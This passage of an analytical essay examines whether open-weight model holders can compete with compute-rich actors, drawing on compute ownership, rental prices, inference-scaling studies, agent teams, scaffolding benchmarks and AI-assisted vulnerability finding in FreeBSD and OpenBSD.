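| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents from Amazon, Google and others |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta, plus some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its own data centres |

We can use these numbers to put a price on R. OpenAI used roughly half its compute for inference in 2025, or about 870,000 H100-equivalents. To stay within a thousand to one, a coalition would have needed about 870 H100s. H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that rate, the coalition would pay about $21 million a year. A large charity or a city government could afford that, but a newsroom with a single eight-GPU server would face a ratio of about 109,000 to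 one. OpenAI could also double the ratio by temporarily moving its research chips to inference. Its fleet has certainly grown since 2025, as it expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

A few sites hold much of this compute. In November 2026 the largest by current power was Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 had the most computing capacity, despite using less power than New Carlisle.

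According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing capacity, because the Chinese chips do less than half as much computing per watt. The record computing capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, so a coalition that bought a fixed number of chips would quickly fall behind the leaders.

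### What is left to rent

Anyone who can't own chips can rent them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five laboratories in the table used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest has many uses, such as choosing the posts and advertisements that people see on Instagram, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of it a coalition could rent. Google has said that about half its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but this includes companies using Google's own Gemini models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes the split between rented chips, in-house laboratories and products at the big companies as quite unclear.

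A coalition also has to outbid other renters, some of them very rich. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the whole of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cited figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that between January and October 2026 rental prices rose 160% for an H200, 120% for a B200 and 35% for the older H100. The firm invests in AI companies, but its figures came from a price-data company, Ornn Data, and Epoch AI also reported that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% by May. Large technology companies protect themselves with long-term contracts, while smaller clouds and startups may pay more, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*.

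Geography limits renting too. Gomes cited a 2024 survey that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. A coalition in a country without them can rent from abroad, but it then depends on a foreign company and a foreign government as well as its own budget.

Even the developers of open-weight models can run short of compute. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. Within 48 hours, requests had brought its computing cluster close to its limit, and on 19 July the company stopped accepting new consumer subscribers, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026). Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026) reported that Moonshot reserved all its compute for existing customers and planned to reopen subscriptions gradually as it added more.

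Moonshot published the weights about a week later. Other companies could then run Kimi K3 on their own chips, which Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* treated as a competitive advantage for Moonshot. Customers whom Moonshot had turned away could now go elsewhere, so publishing the weights relieved the shortage, which supports the case for open weights. But those customers had to go to companies with spare GPUs, which fits Amodei's claim that open weights move power towards the owners of compute. The episode is weaker evidence that open-weight developers are especially short of chips. Anthropic also cut its customers' quotas at peak hours, and the surge in demand from curious consumers after a launch differs from the demand of a steady programme of work. Z.ai still seems to have concluded that it needs more compute of its own, since it is building a one-gigawatt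 data centre, according to Aspiring for Intelligence's *Open Weights, Many Winners*.

### Falling prices and an unchanged ratio

Inference keeps getting cheaper, so all of this may seem temporary. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford AI Index figures that Gomes cited. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At these rates, newsrooms will be able to afford work in a few years that only large companies can afford today.

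Falling token prices matter a great deal to the newsroom, but the compute-rich actor pays the lower price too. If the price falls tenfold, the coalition's 100 copies become 1,000, the compute-rich actor's 100,000 become a million, and the ratio R is still 1,000. Most of the fall comes from better models and software, which open-weight developers share with everybody. That is why tokens became cheaper while chips became more expensive to rent.

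R could even grow. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled. If the compute-rich actor's compute kept quadrupling each year and the coalition's kept tripling, a ratio of 1,000 would reach about 1,330 after one year and 1,780 after two. Prices for the largest models may not keep falling either. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year while demand grows about tenfold, and expected the price of the best models' tokens to rise. It called these estimates highly uncertain, partly because much of the demand may be for small models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a recent sign in favour of supply, at least for agents: capacity for running them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

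If an opponent can't change the size of a task, weight holders need only enough compute to finish it, however much the opponent has. Examples include translating a country's laws, giving each member of a co-operative an assistant, and checking one published version of a program for faults. The same is true of the biological attacks that Amodei feared, and falling compute prices help those attackers too.

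If somebody leaked a million pages of a ministry's accounts to a newsroom, at 500 words a page, the newsroom would have about 670 million tokens to read. One of DeepSeek's 2025 servers read about 32,000 tokens a second, excluding text it had already stored, so it would finish in under six hours. At the cheapest hosted price for Ergo, reading the pages would cost about $600 and writing a 100-token note on each would add $270, no matter how many chips the ministry had.

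But the ministry could add to the pile by having 1,000 such servers write plausible false records, which would produce about 8.6 million tokens a second. The newsroom's server can read two to five times as fast as it writes, based on DeepSeek's figures, but it would still get through less than 1% of the new pages.

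## What more compute buys when the model is the same

Copies of a model can easily divide the work of reading or writing a million pages. Finding one hidden payment is a single problem, so someone with a thousand times the compute has to choose how to use it. One copy can work for longer, many copies can try separately while their owner keeps the best result, or the copies can work as a team. Researchers have tested all three with the same model, and the returns vary widely.

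### Longer attempts

An AI agent uses tokens every time it reads a file, runs a command or looks at a result. Testers usually set a token budget, a limit on the tokens an agent may use in one attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, suspected that its limits were hiding what newer models could do. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI ran models from November 2025 and earlier on a set of private hacking exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. When the record of earlier steps grew too long, a tool condensed it so the agent could continue. The security company Irregular ran a similar test with a limit of 1,000 steps.

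Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Older models gained less from the extra tokens, while newer ones kept improving at the largest budgets. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI illustrated the effect with a hypothetical model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points each time the token budget doubles. Increasing the budget a thousandfold takes about ten doublings, so on the same trend it would add about 50 points. But each further five points would require doubling the budget again, and success rates cannot exceed 100%.

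McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at AISI, tried the same approach on a wider range of tasks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five standard tests, with five attempts at each task under each set of rules. The table compares the budget testers commonly use with the much larger one the team allowed.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
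|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains in software partly reflect starting budgets that were already large. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software scores by about 25%. HealthBench is stronger evidence that extra compute can have little effect, because scores there barely rose with a budget over 600 times as large. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The FrontierMath figure is less reliable because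 the team used only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

Other tests have found smaller gains from extra compute. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model gained almost nothing from a much larger token budget on a set of hacking tasks, although it had hit the token limit in about 81% of its failures. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) shows success rising with spending on attack tasks, but on a defensive test the runs that spent the most did not necessarily do best. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, thinks that on most tasks today the returns to extra spending flatten sooner for agents than for people. Returns seem to flatten later for newer models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving before the others did.

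### The minimum budget

AISI also compared the tokens an agent needs with the time a skilled person needs for the same task. It used 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. For each, it took the cheapest successful run by any of the models tested. The relationship followed a power law:

tokens needed = c × (human time)^b

where c is a constant and b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. Doubling the human time therefore multiplies the tokens by between 1.6 and 2.

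AISI's rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week gives only rough orders of magnitude. It implies that each step multiplies the tokens by about a thousand, but on the fitted curve, with b at 1.0, an hour-long task needs only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. Task length is also only loosely related to token use for any single task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a modest correlation between experts' difficulty ratings and token use on 500 software tasks. About 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. Few of the 500 tasks took more than four hours, though, and a trend is harder to see over a short range.

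A holder with less compute than a task requires usually gets nothing, rather than a partial solution. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), agents on a small local system used up their token budget before writing anything. Doubling the budget from 115,000 output tokens to 230,000 raised the successes to 32 out of 62 on one machine and 9 out of 10 on a pair. It also cut the energy used per solved task by a factor of 8 to 14.

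The minimum compute cost for a single problem is often quite low for organisations with some money. AISI's 50-million-token attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. In one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. That many tokens cost about $27 at Ergo's cheapest hosted price if nearly all of them are input. In a test by Epoch AI, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild a program that would take an engineer weeks to rebuild, which would cost about $900 at the same price.

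The newsroom can probably find $900 for one important investigation, but a thousand investigations would cost $900,000. A token budget limits how many tokens an attempt uses, not how fast it uses them, so the newsroom or any other holder of the model with slow chips can spread an attempt over weeks if there is no deadline. Someone trying to stop a fast-moving seizure of power doesn't have that much time.

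More compute also lets a model reliably complete longer tasks. When the best recent models' budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the hacking tasks they solved 80% of the time grew from about 2 hours of human work to about 14. If twenty times the tokens kept giving seven times the length, a thousand times the tokens would make the tasks about 90 times as long, but nobody has tested this. At some point a model probably fails for reasons that more tokens can't fix. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* argues that performance levels off after a certain number of tokens.

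### Many separate attempts

The simplest way to use more copies is to give them all the same problem. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 1%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success and 1,000 give a 99.996% chance. In the table, each copy makes one attempt, so the coalition makes 100 attempts and the compute-rich actor makes 100,000.

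| Chance of success per attempt (p) | 1 attempt | 100 attempts (coalition) | 1,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts (compute-rich actor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A thousandfold advantage makes no difference in the top row, because the coalition succeeds anyway, but it is overwhelming in the fourth. No number of copies helps in the last row, which covers any problem that needs a fact the model can't obtain or an idea it will never produce.

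In practice, repeated attempts solve fewer tasks than the formula predicts. *FC-SWE* (2026) reports results for a software agent that had up to 11 tries at each of 500 tasks, with a test after every try. The agent solved 27.9% of the tasks on the first try. If p were 27.9% for every task, it would have solved about 97% of them within 11 tries, but it solved only 61.1%.

The main reason is that p differs from task to task. Suppose the agent could solve 60% of the tasks a little under half the time and the other 40% never. It would solve about 28% on the first try, and no number of retries would take it past 60%. The real success rate rose more gradually, but it too had nearly flattened by the eleventh try, which added only 0.6 points. So the average success rate on a set of tasks is a poor guide to what repeated attempts will achieve on the hard ones.

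For the same total number of tokens, many short attempts sometimes beat one long one. On Humanity's Last Exam, at least one of ten short runs found the answer 61% of the time, against 42% for a single run with ten times the budget. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro the difference was only about three points, since each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and that splitting it made three of them worse on FrontierMath. If that continues, extra copies will add less to any single problem, while many weight holders will still be able to afford one long run.

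### Recognising the right answer

The formula gives the chance that at least one of the generated answers is right. Finding that answer requires a verifier, a quick and reliable test of whether an answer is right. A program can check a password, a formal proof or code that must pass given tests, but no comparable test exists for whether a payment was a bribe.

Suppose p is 1% and the only available test accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. From 100 attempts, the coalition can expect 1 right answer and about 5 false alarms. From 100,000 attempts, the compute-rich actor can expect 1,000 right answers and 4,950 false alarms. Either way, only about one accepted answer in six is right, and people have to work out which. Running more copies doesn't improve that proportion, but a test that accepted only 0.1% of the wrong answers would raise it to about nine in ten. Taking a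 vote among the copies would do more harm than good here, since 99% of them are wrong.

McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of a verifier by letting models submit answer after answer, sometimes telling them whether each was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even the 9.3 is generous, because the team gave credit if any submission was right, whether or not the model would have chosen it. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the tests. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. (In a small pilot, using another model to pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some tests.)

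### Teams of agents

A team of agents can divide a task, whereas separate attempts repeat the same work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team design and test, giving teams and single agents the same tools and the same total amount of work. On financial analysis, a team with a manager scored 81% higher than one agent, because its members could look into filings and news at the same time. On a planning test set in Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than one agent. One agent made a wall in three steps, while a team assigned one member to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could see.

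Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The peer-reviewed version of the study is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). The study's statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results, and the two coding tests used only 20 tasks for each combination, so the 45% mark is better treated as a tendency than as a threshold.

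Several other experiments found that teamwork did harm:

- Diyi Yang of Stanford, in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, said that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they share work in pairs.
- In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams made up of copies of one model improved up to a certain size and then got worse, most sharply on reasoning problems. Teams of small models only got worse.
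- *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models where helping a teammate cost nothing, and the more capable models were not reliably more cooperative.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that anyone proposing a team of agents to deal with users should have to show that it helps.

The teams in Kim's study had to divide a fixed budget, but an actor with a thousand times the chips can give its team more. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*. They used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which agents have to write a program that behaves the same way as one they can run but whose code they can't read. Teams beat single agents but cost three to seven times as much and usually took longer to finish.

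The benefit of extra agents depended heavily on what they did. Samway and colleagues found that a lead agent gained from having up to 16 helpers, the most they tried, if the helpers explored the original program before anyone wrote code. Two cheap helpers raised the score by 3.2% over a single agent, and 16 raised it by 7.1%. With helpers that wrote or tested code, having more than four brought no further gain. Each explorer could find something new about the program, while additional coders only split the same work into smaller pieces for the lead to reassemble. Letting the agents message one another while they worked didn't improve the results.

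Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *Agensh*, ran up to 128 copies of one model for six hours on each of the five hardest ProgramBench tasks. The agents had no manager. They shared a code store, a message channel and a noticeboard, and each one claimed a piece of work, did it, checked it and merged it. One agent passed 19.3% of the hidden tests on average, 8 agents passed 20.7%, 32 passed 26.5% and 128 passed 28.8%.

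They then put 1,024 agents on one of the five, pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. A single agent had passed 33.9% of the tests and 128 agents 50.9%. The 1,024 agents passed 55.1%. This is very close to the thousand-to-one ratio of the example, and it bought about 1.6 times the result. In the formula W = q × N^a, that makes *a* about 0.07, far below the value near 1 that Heim's argument requires. (Test scores are an imperfect measure of work, because the last tests are probably much harder to pass than the first.)

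Larger teams were also faster. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, 32 by the one-hour check and 8 by the 90-minute check. A single agent had not reached 30% after two hours. Going from 8 agents to 128 therefore made the team about three times as fast. A rival working to a deadline might care more about speed than about the final score.

### Why the returns shrink

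Some work has to happen in order. Nobody can test a program before it exists, and a negotiator can't answer an offer that hasn't arrived. If a fraction s of a job must happen in sequence and N copies can share the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If s is 5%, the coalition's 100 copies finish about 17 times as fast as one copy, and the compute-rich actor's 100,000 copies finish 20 times as fast. Having a thousand times as many copies therefore makes the compute-rich actor only about a fifth faster. Spending more money also does little to speed up the sequential part, because one copy writes only somewhat faster on the best hardware than on ordinary hardware.

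Coordination takes a further share. Sixteen agents can form 120 pairs, and 1,024 can form about 524,000, so agents soon can't all keep track of one another. In Kim's study, coordination overhead relative to a single agent ranged from 58%, for agents that worked separately and pooled their answers at the end, to 515%, for teams with both a manager and direct contact between members. Zhan's agents partly solved the problem by specialising. At 128 agents, they chose reviewers with relevant experience, and at 1,024, several served as integrators, merging code that other agents handed over.

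Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Their outputs differ slightly because the model picks its words partly at random, but they all have the same knowledge and gaps. On Humanity's Last Exam, even when the model was told that each answer was wrong, 46% of runs ended because it had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. Only 4% ended because it ran out of tokens.

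Statisticians have a standard way to calculate how much shared error matters when people average many opinions. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r, then k copies are worth only

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent opinions. With r = 0.1, a figure chosen for illustration, the coalition's 100 copies are worth about 9 independent opinions and the actor's 100,000 are worth 10. Nothing above 10 is possible, however many chips someone buys. Adding a different model to the panel would do more than adding another million copies of the same one, and the coalition can download a different model as easily as its rival can.

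### Where a thousandfold advantage counts

| Kind of task | Example | Value of a thousandfold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Endless supply of separate jobs | Reading every message that a population sends | Decisive |
| Rare success that a verifier can confirm | Searching for a proof that a program can check | Decisive |
| Divisible work with a short deadline | Searching a seized archive overnight | Decisive if the coalition would finish too late |
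| One large project with connected parts | Rebuilding a complex program | Modest |
| Work that happens mostly in sequence | Negotiating, or planning where each step depends on the last | Little or none |
| Judgement that nobody can check | Deciding whether an official acted in bad faith | Little or none |
| Problem that one copy nearly always solves | Summarising a published contract | None |
| Problem that the model can never solve | Finding a payment that appears in no record | None |

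These categories favour the two sides unequally. Mass surveillance consists almost entirely of separate jobs, so a government that wants to watch everyone gets close to the full thousandfold benefit. Exposing one abuse is often a single problem, and a newsroom can match the government if one affordable attempt is enough. The newsroom falls behind when it has to guess where to look, because then it too faces an enormous number of separate jobs.

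A task can also change category when the model improves. If a new open-weight model raises the chance of success per attempt from 0.01% to 10%, the coalition's 100 copies go from almost certain failure to almost certain success, and the actor's other 99,900 copies no longer matter for that task. The actor can then use them on harder problems, where the chance per attempt is still 0.01%. Conversely, a large stock of chips that was nearly useless on a problem becomes useful when someone writes a reliable verifier for answers that only people could judge before.

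## Scaffolding, tools and deployment know-how

Most of what turns a file of weights into a system that completes tasks is software that somebody has to write, such as a verifier. The rest is skill, such as knowing which tools to give a model and when to doubt its answers. People who have the weights can copy both the software and the skill, unlike chips, so they might catch up faster here than in other areas.

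### From a request to a result

Suppose a shop in the federation of co-operatives asks whether one employee could read another's pay records through its payroll system. The federation has Ergo's weights and enough GPUs to run them.

A request goes first to serving software, such as vLLM or llama.cpp, which runs the model. This software must put each request in the format used in the model's training. If the format is wrong, the answers get worse without any error message.

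The scaffold gives the model a list of tools and instructions for using them. The model might request a search of the code for every place that reads a pay record, and the scaffold returns the result and waits for the next request. Engineers call this cycle the agent loop. It breaks if the scaffold can't read the model's output. *System Over Model* describes a scanner that Stanislav Fort built around gpt-5.4-nano, then OpenAI's smallest model. The model could spot a flaw more than 20 years old in an operating system, but it couldn't reliably write its findings in a standard data format, so Fort had to write a lot of code just to read them.

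The scaffold also includes rules for which requests to refuse. The federation would probably give the agent a copy of the code, without access to the live payroll or the internet. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, let their agents read files but not change them, and stopped each stage after 15 minutes or 30 tool uses. The rules need to be strict enough to keep an agent from damaging or leaking something, but still let it run the test that would settle the question.

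After a few hundred steps, the record of the work is longer than the model can read at once. The scaffold must then delete the oldest part, condense it or have the model keep notes in a file. This choice can matter a great deal, as the next comparison shows.

To recognise a fault, the agent also has to know who is supposed to see pay records. That rule may be in a staff handbook, in an old email or only in the payroll manager's head. Somebody has to find it, get permission to use it and put it where the agent can read it.

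Before the federation trusts an answer, it should find out how often the agent is wrong. It can run the agent on an old version of the payroll system that has a known fault, then on the repaired version, and count the misses and false alarms. If the results are poor, the federation might fine-tune the model. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes a fine-tuned 7-billion-weight model that ran on one GPU and matched much larger commercial models at attacking simulated networks, but notes that evidence about open-weight security agents is still scarce.

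Finally, a person has to decide whether the reported fault is real, and a programmer has to repair it. This step is slow even for well-funded organisations. Anthropic searched 281 open-source projects with its Claude Mythos Preview model and found 23,019 possible faults. By 22 May 2026, outside security firms had checked 1,900 of them and confirmed about 91%, and the projects had adopted 97 repairs, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Anthropic blamed the delay on a shortage of people to do the checking.

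### The same model in two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by making moves. People can solve all of the games, and an AI system's score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score in September 2026 was 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another.

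The two scaffolds differed in what they preserved between moves. The one ARC Prize calls Standard, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. Provider Adapter also preserves the long private reasoning that the model writes before each move, and condenses the history when it gets too long.

OpenAI had already examined how much scaffolding matters with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the test's official scaffold deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead of deleting old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,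 and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize runs the test independently and got an even larger jump in points with Astra. The headline figures slightly exaggerate the gap because they come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 98.6% in the other. ARC Prize also has good reason to keep the Standard scaffold, because it treats every company's model alike and tests whether a model can manage its own notes.

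With the better scaffold, Astra also used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast on the games it solved with both. Its score with the Standard scaffold ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting, but with the better one it never fell below 96.7%. If the coalition's scaffold uses twice as many tokens as the compute-rich actor's, a thousandfold gap in chips has the same effect as a 2,000-to-one gap.

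A weight holder could easily copy this particular improvement. An open-weight model writes its reasoning on the holder's own machine, so the holder can keep that reasoning by changing the scaffold. Realising that the scaffold is at fault is harder, because a low score naturally suggests that the model is weak.

Other tests show how much the effect of scaffolding varies. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) tested several models in four scaffolds on long, multilingual office tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compared the software-repair scores that developers reported with their own scaffolds to the best scores from open scaffolds.

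| Model | Test | Weaker scaffold | Stronger scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | Office tasks | 69.8% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (open) | Office tasks | 66.6% | 79.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | Software repair | 77.6% | 80.9% |

The score of the open-weight model GLM-5.1 varied by less than one point across the scaffolds in *PolyWorkBench*. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code on AI research tasks in three scaffolds. The model's best-of-three scores were about the same in all three, but its average scores were about five points higher in Moonshot's own scaffold and in the free OpenCode than in Anthropic's Claude Code. A better scaffold can therefore make a model more reliable without making it more capable, which helps a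 holder who can run a task only once.

At the other extreme, *Mingbird* (2026) reports that Starace compared five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, and found that the same model's score differed by up to 28 points between scaffolds. The effect is probably large when an agent has to remember a lot or the scaffold doesn't suit the model.

More elaborate scaffolds aren't reliably better. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that a deliberately minimal scaffold scored 76.8% with a Claude model, close to a full-featured scaffold's 77.6%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes an agent whose success rate rose from 80% to 100% when its tools were cut from 15 to two. A small organisation can therefore build something useful without a large engineering team, but it needs someone who can tell which parts to leave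 out.

### AISLE's claim about small models

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Fort, the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, argued that the system around the model mattered more than the model itself. AISLE sells AI systems for finding such flaws, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

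In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort examined two flaws that Anthropic had showcased. One was in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, where code copied data from a remote user into a 128-byte space without checking that it would fit. Fort cut out the function that contained the flaw, described its surroundings and sent this in a single request to eight cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight found the flaw, including the smallest, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, which uses 3.6 billion of its weights for each token.

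The other flaw was in OpenBSD, a similar system, and depended on a counter passing its highest value and starting again. Only GPT-OSS-120B reconstructed the whole flaw. The open-weight model Kimi K2 reconstructed part of it, and another model classified the code as safe.

Fort also tested models on the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. GPT-OSS-120B correctly found no flaw every time, but GPT-OSS-20B, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported one in all of their runs. Because these three models reported a flaw whether or not there was one, their results on the original function are less impressive than they seem.

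The main objection is that Fort had already done the hardest part by choosing which code to show the models. FreeBSD's core has about 35,000 files, and his models saw one function. A penetration tester pointed out in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* that the prompt in the OpenBSD test also told them to consider what happens when the counter starts again. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested this objection in *Needles and haystacks* (2026) by asking three leading closed models and two that it classed as open-source to find each flaw in the whole file. By my count, only three of the 80 attempts on the two flaws named the right function as the main finding.

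The next table shows how often models found the FreeBSD flaw in different set-ups. The middle column combines Semgrep's result for GPT-5.4 with David and Gervais's for Kimi K2. The last column shows results from the scanner that Fort published a week after his first article.

| Model | Function alone | Whole file, other testers | Whole file, Fort's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
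| Kimi K2 (open) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open) | 3 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (open) | 3 of 3 | Not tested | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B (open) | 3 of 3 | Not tested | 1 of 3 |

These samples are tiny and the testers judged success differently. Fort also wrote his scanner after Anthropic had described the flaw, so he may have benefited from hindsight. Still, the results support both the critics' claim that isolating the function made the task much easier and Fort's claim that software can do some of the isolating.

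His simple scanner first has a cheap model write a short briefing on each file, covering what the code does and where outside data enters. The model then uses the briefing to look for flaws, and the scanner tries to refute each finding with several more rounds of questions. GPT-OSS-20B had reported a flaw in the repaired function every time, but it no longer did so after those extra rounds.

Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD core, about 7.5 million lines of code. He and his colleagues checked the 30 to 40 most promising findings and reported several real faults. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one of them. All their work that weekend, including the other tests, cost less than $100 in model fees. However, they used the closed gpt-5.4-nano for the full scan and tested the open-weight models only on files they knew contained a flaw.

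AISLE later ran a larger test, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), which tried ten cheap models in one scaffold on 95 flaws that AISLE's own system had found. With four attempts at each flaw, the best closed model found 65 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash found 62. The researchers again gave the scaffold the files that contained the flaws, and they didn't check whether the models' other findings were false alarms. The typical model found only 31% of the flaws in code written in C, the language of much basic infrastructure.

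Refining the scaffold made little difference. Adding the written briefing raised the share of flaws found from 51.9% to 54.1%, and using three rounds of checks and a final judge instead of one round had a similarly small effect. Running the scanner four times instead of once found 12 to 20 more flaws per model. So once a weight holder has a decent scaffold, the number of flaws they find may again be limited by chips.

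The payroll question is closer to a test in Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, which covered faults that let one user open another user's records. An open-weight model found more of these faults than Mythos, with fewer false alarms, and cost $4.29 a run. However, Semgrep judged the two models by different methods and had Mythos look for many other kinds of fault at the same time. Even so, a downloadable model in a suitable scaffold seems good enough for the federation's purpose.

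### Who maintains the free software

Much of this know-how is already public. Fort released his scanner, and ARC Prize publishes both of its scaffolds. Models can also write scaffolds. In a third scaffold, which let Astra run its own code, Astra built a separate set of tools for each game, including a program that finds routes through a maze. *Mingbird* lists several systems that search automatically for better scaffolds. If both sides have the same weights, the coalition's copies can write tools as well as the compute-rich actor's copies can.

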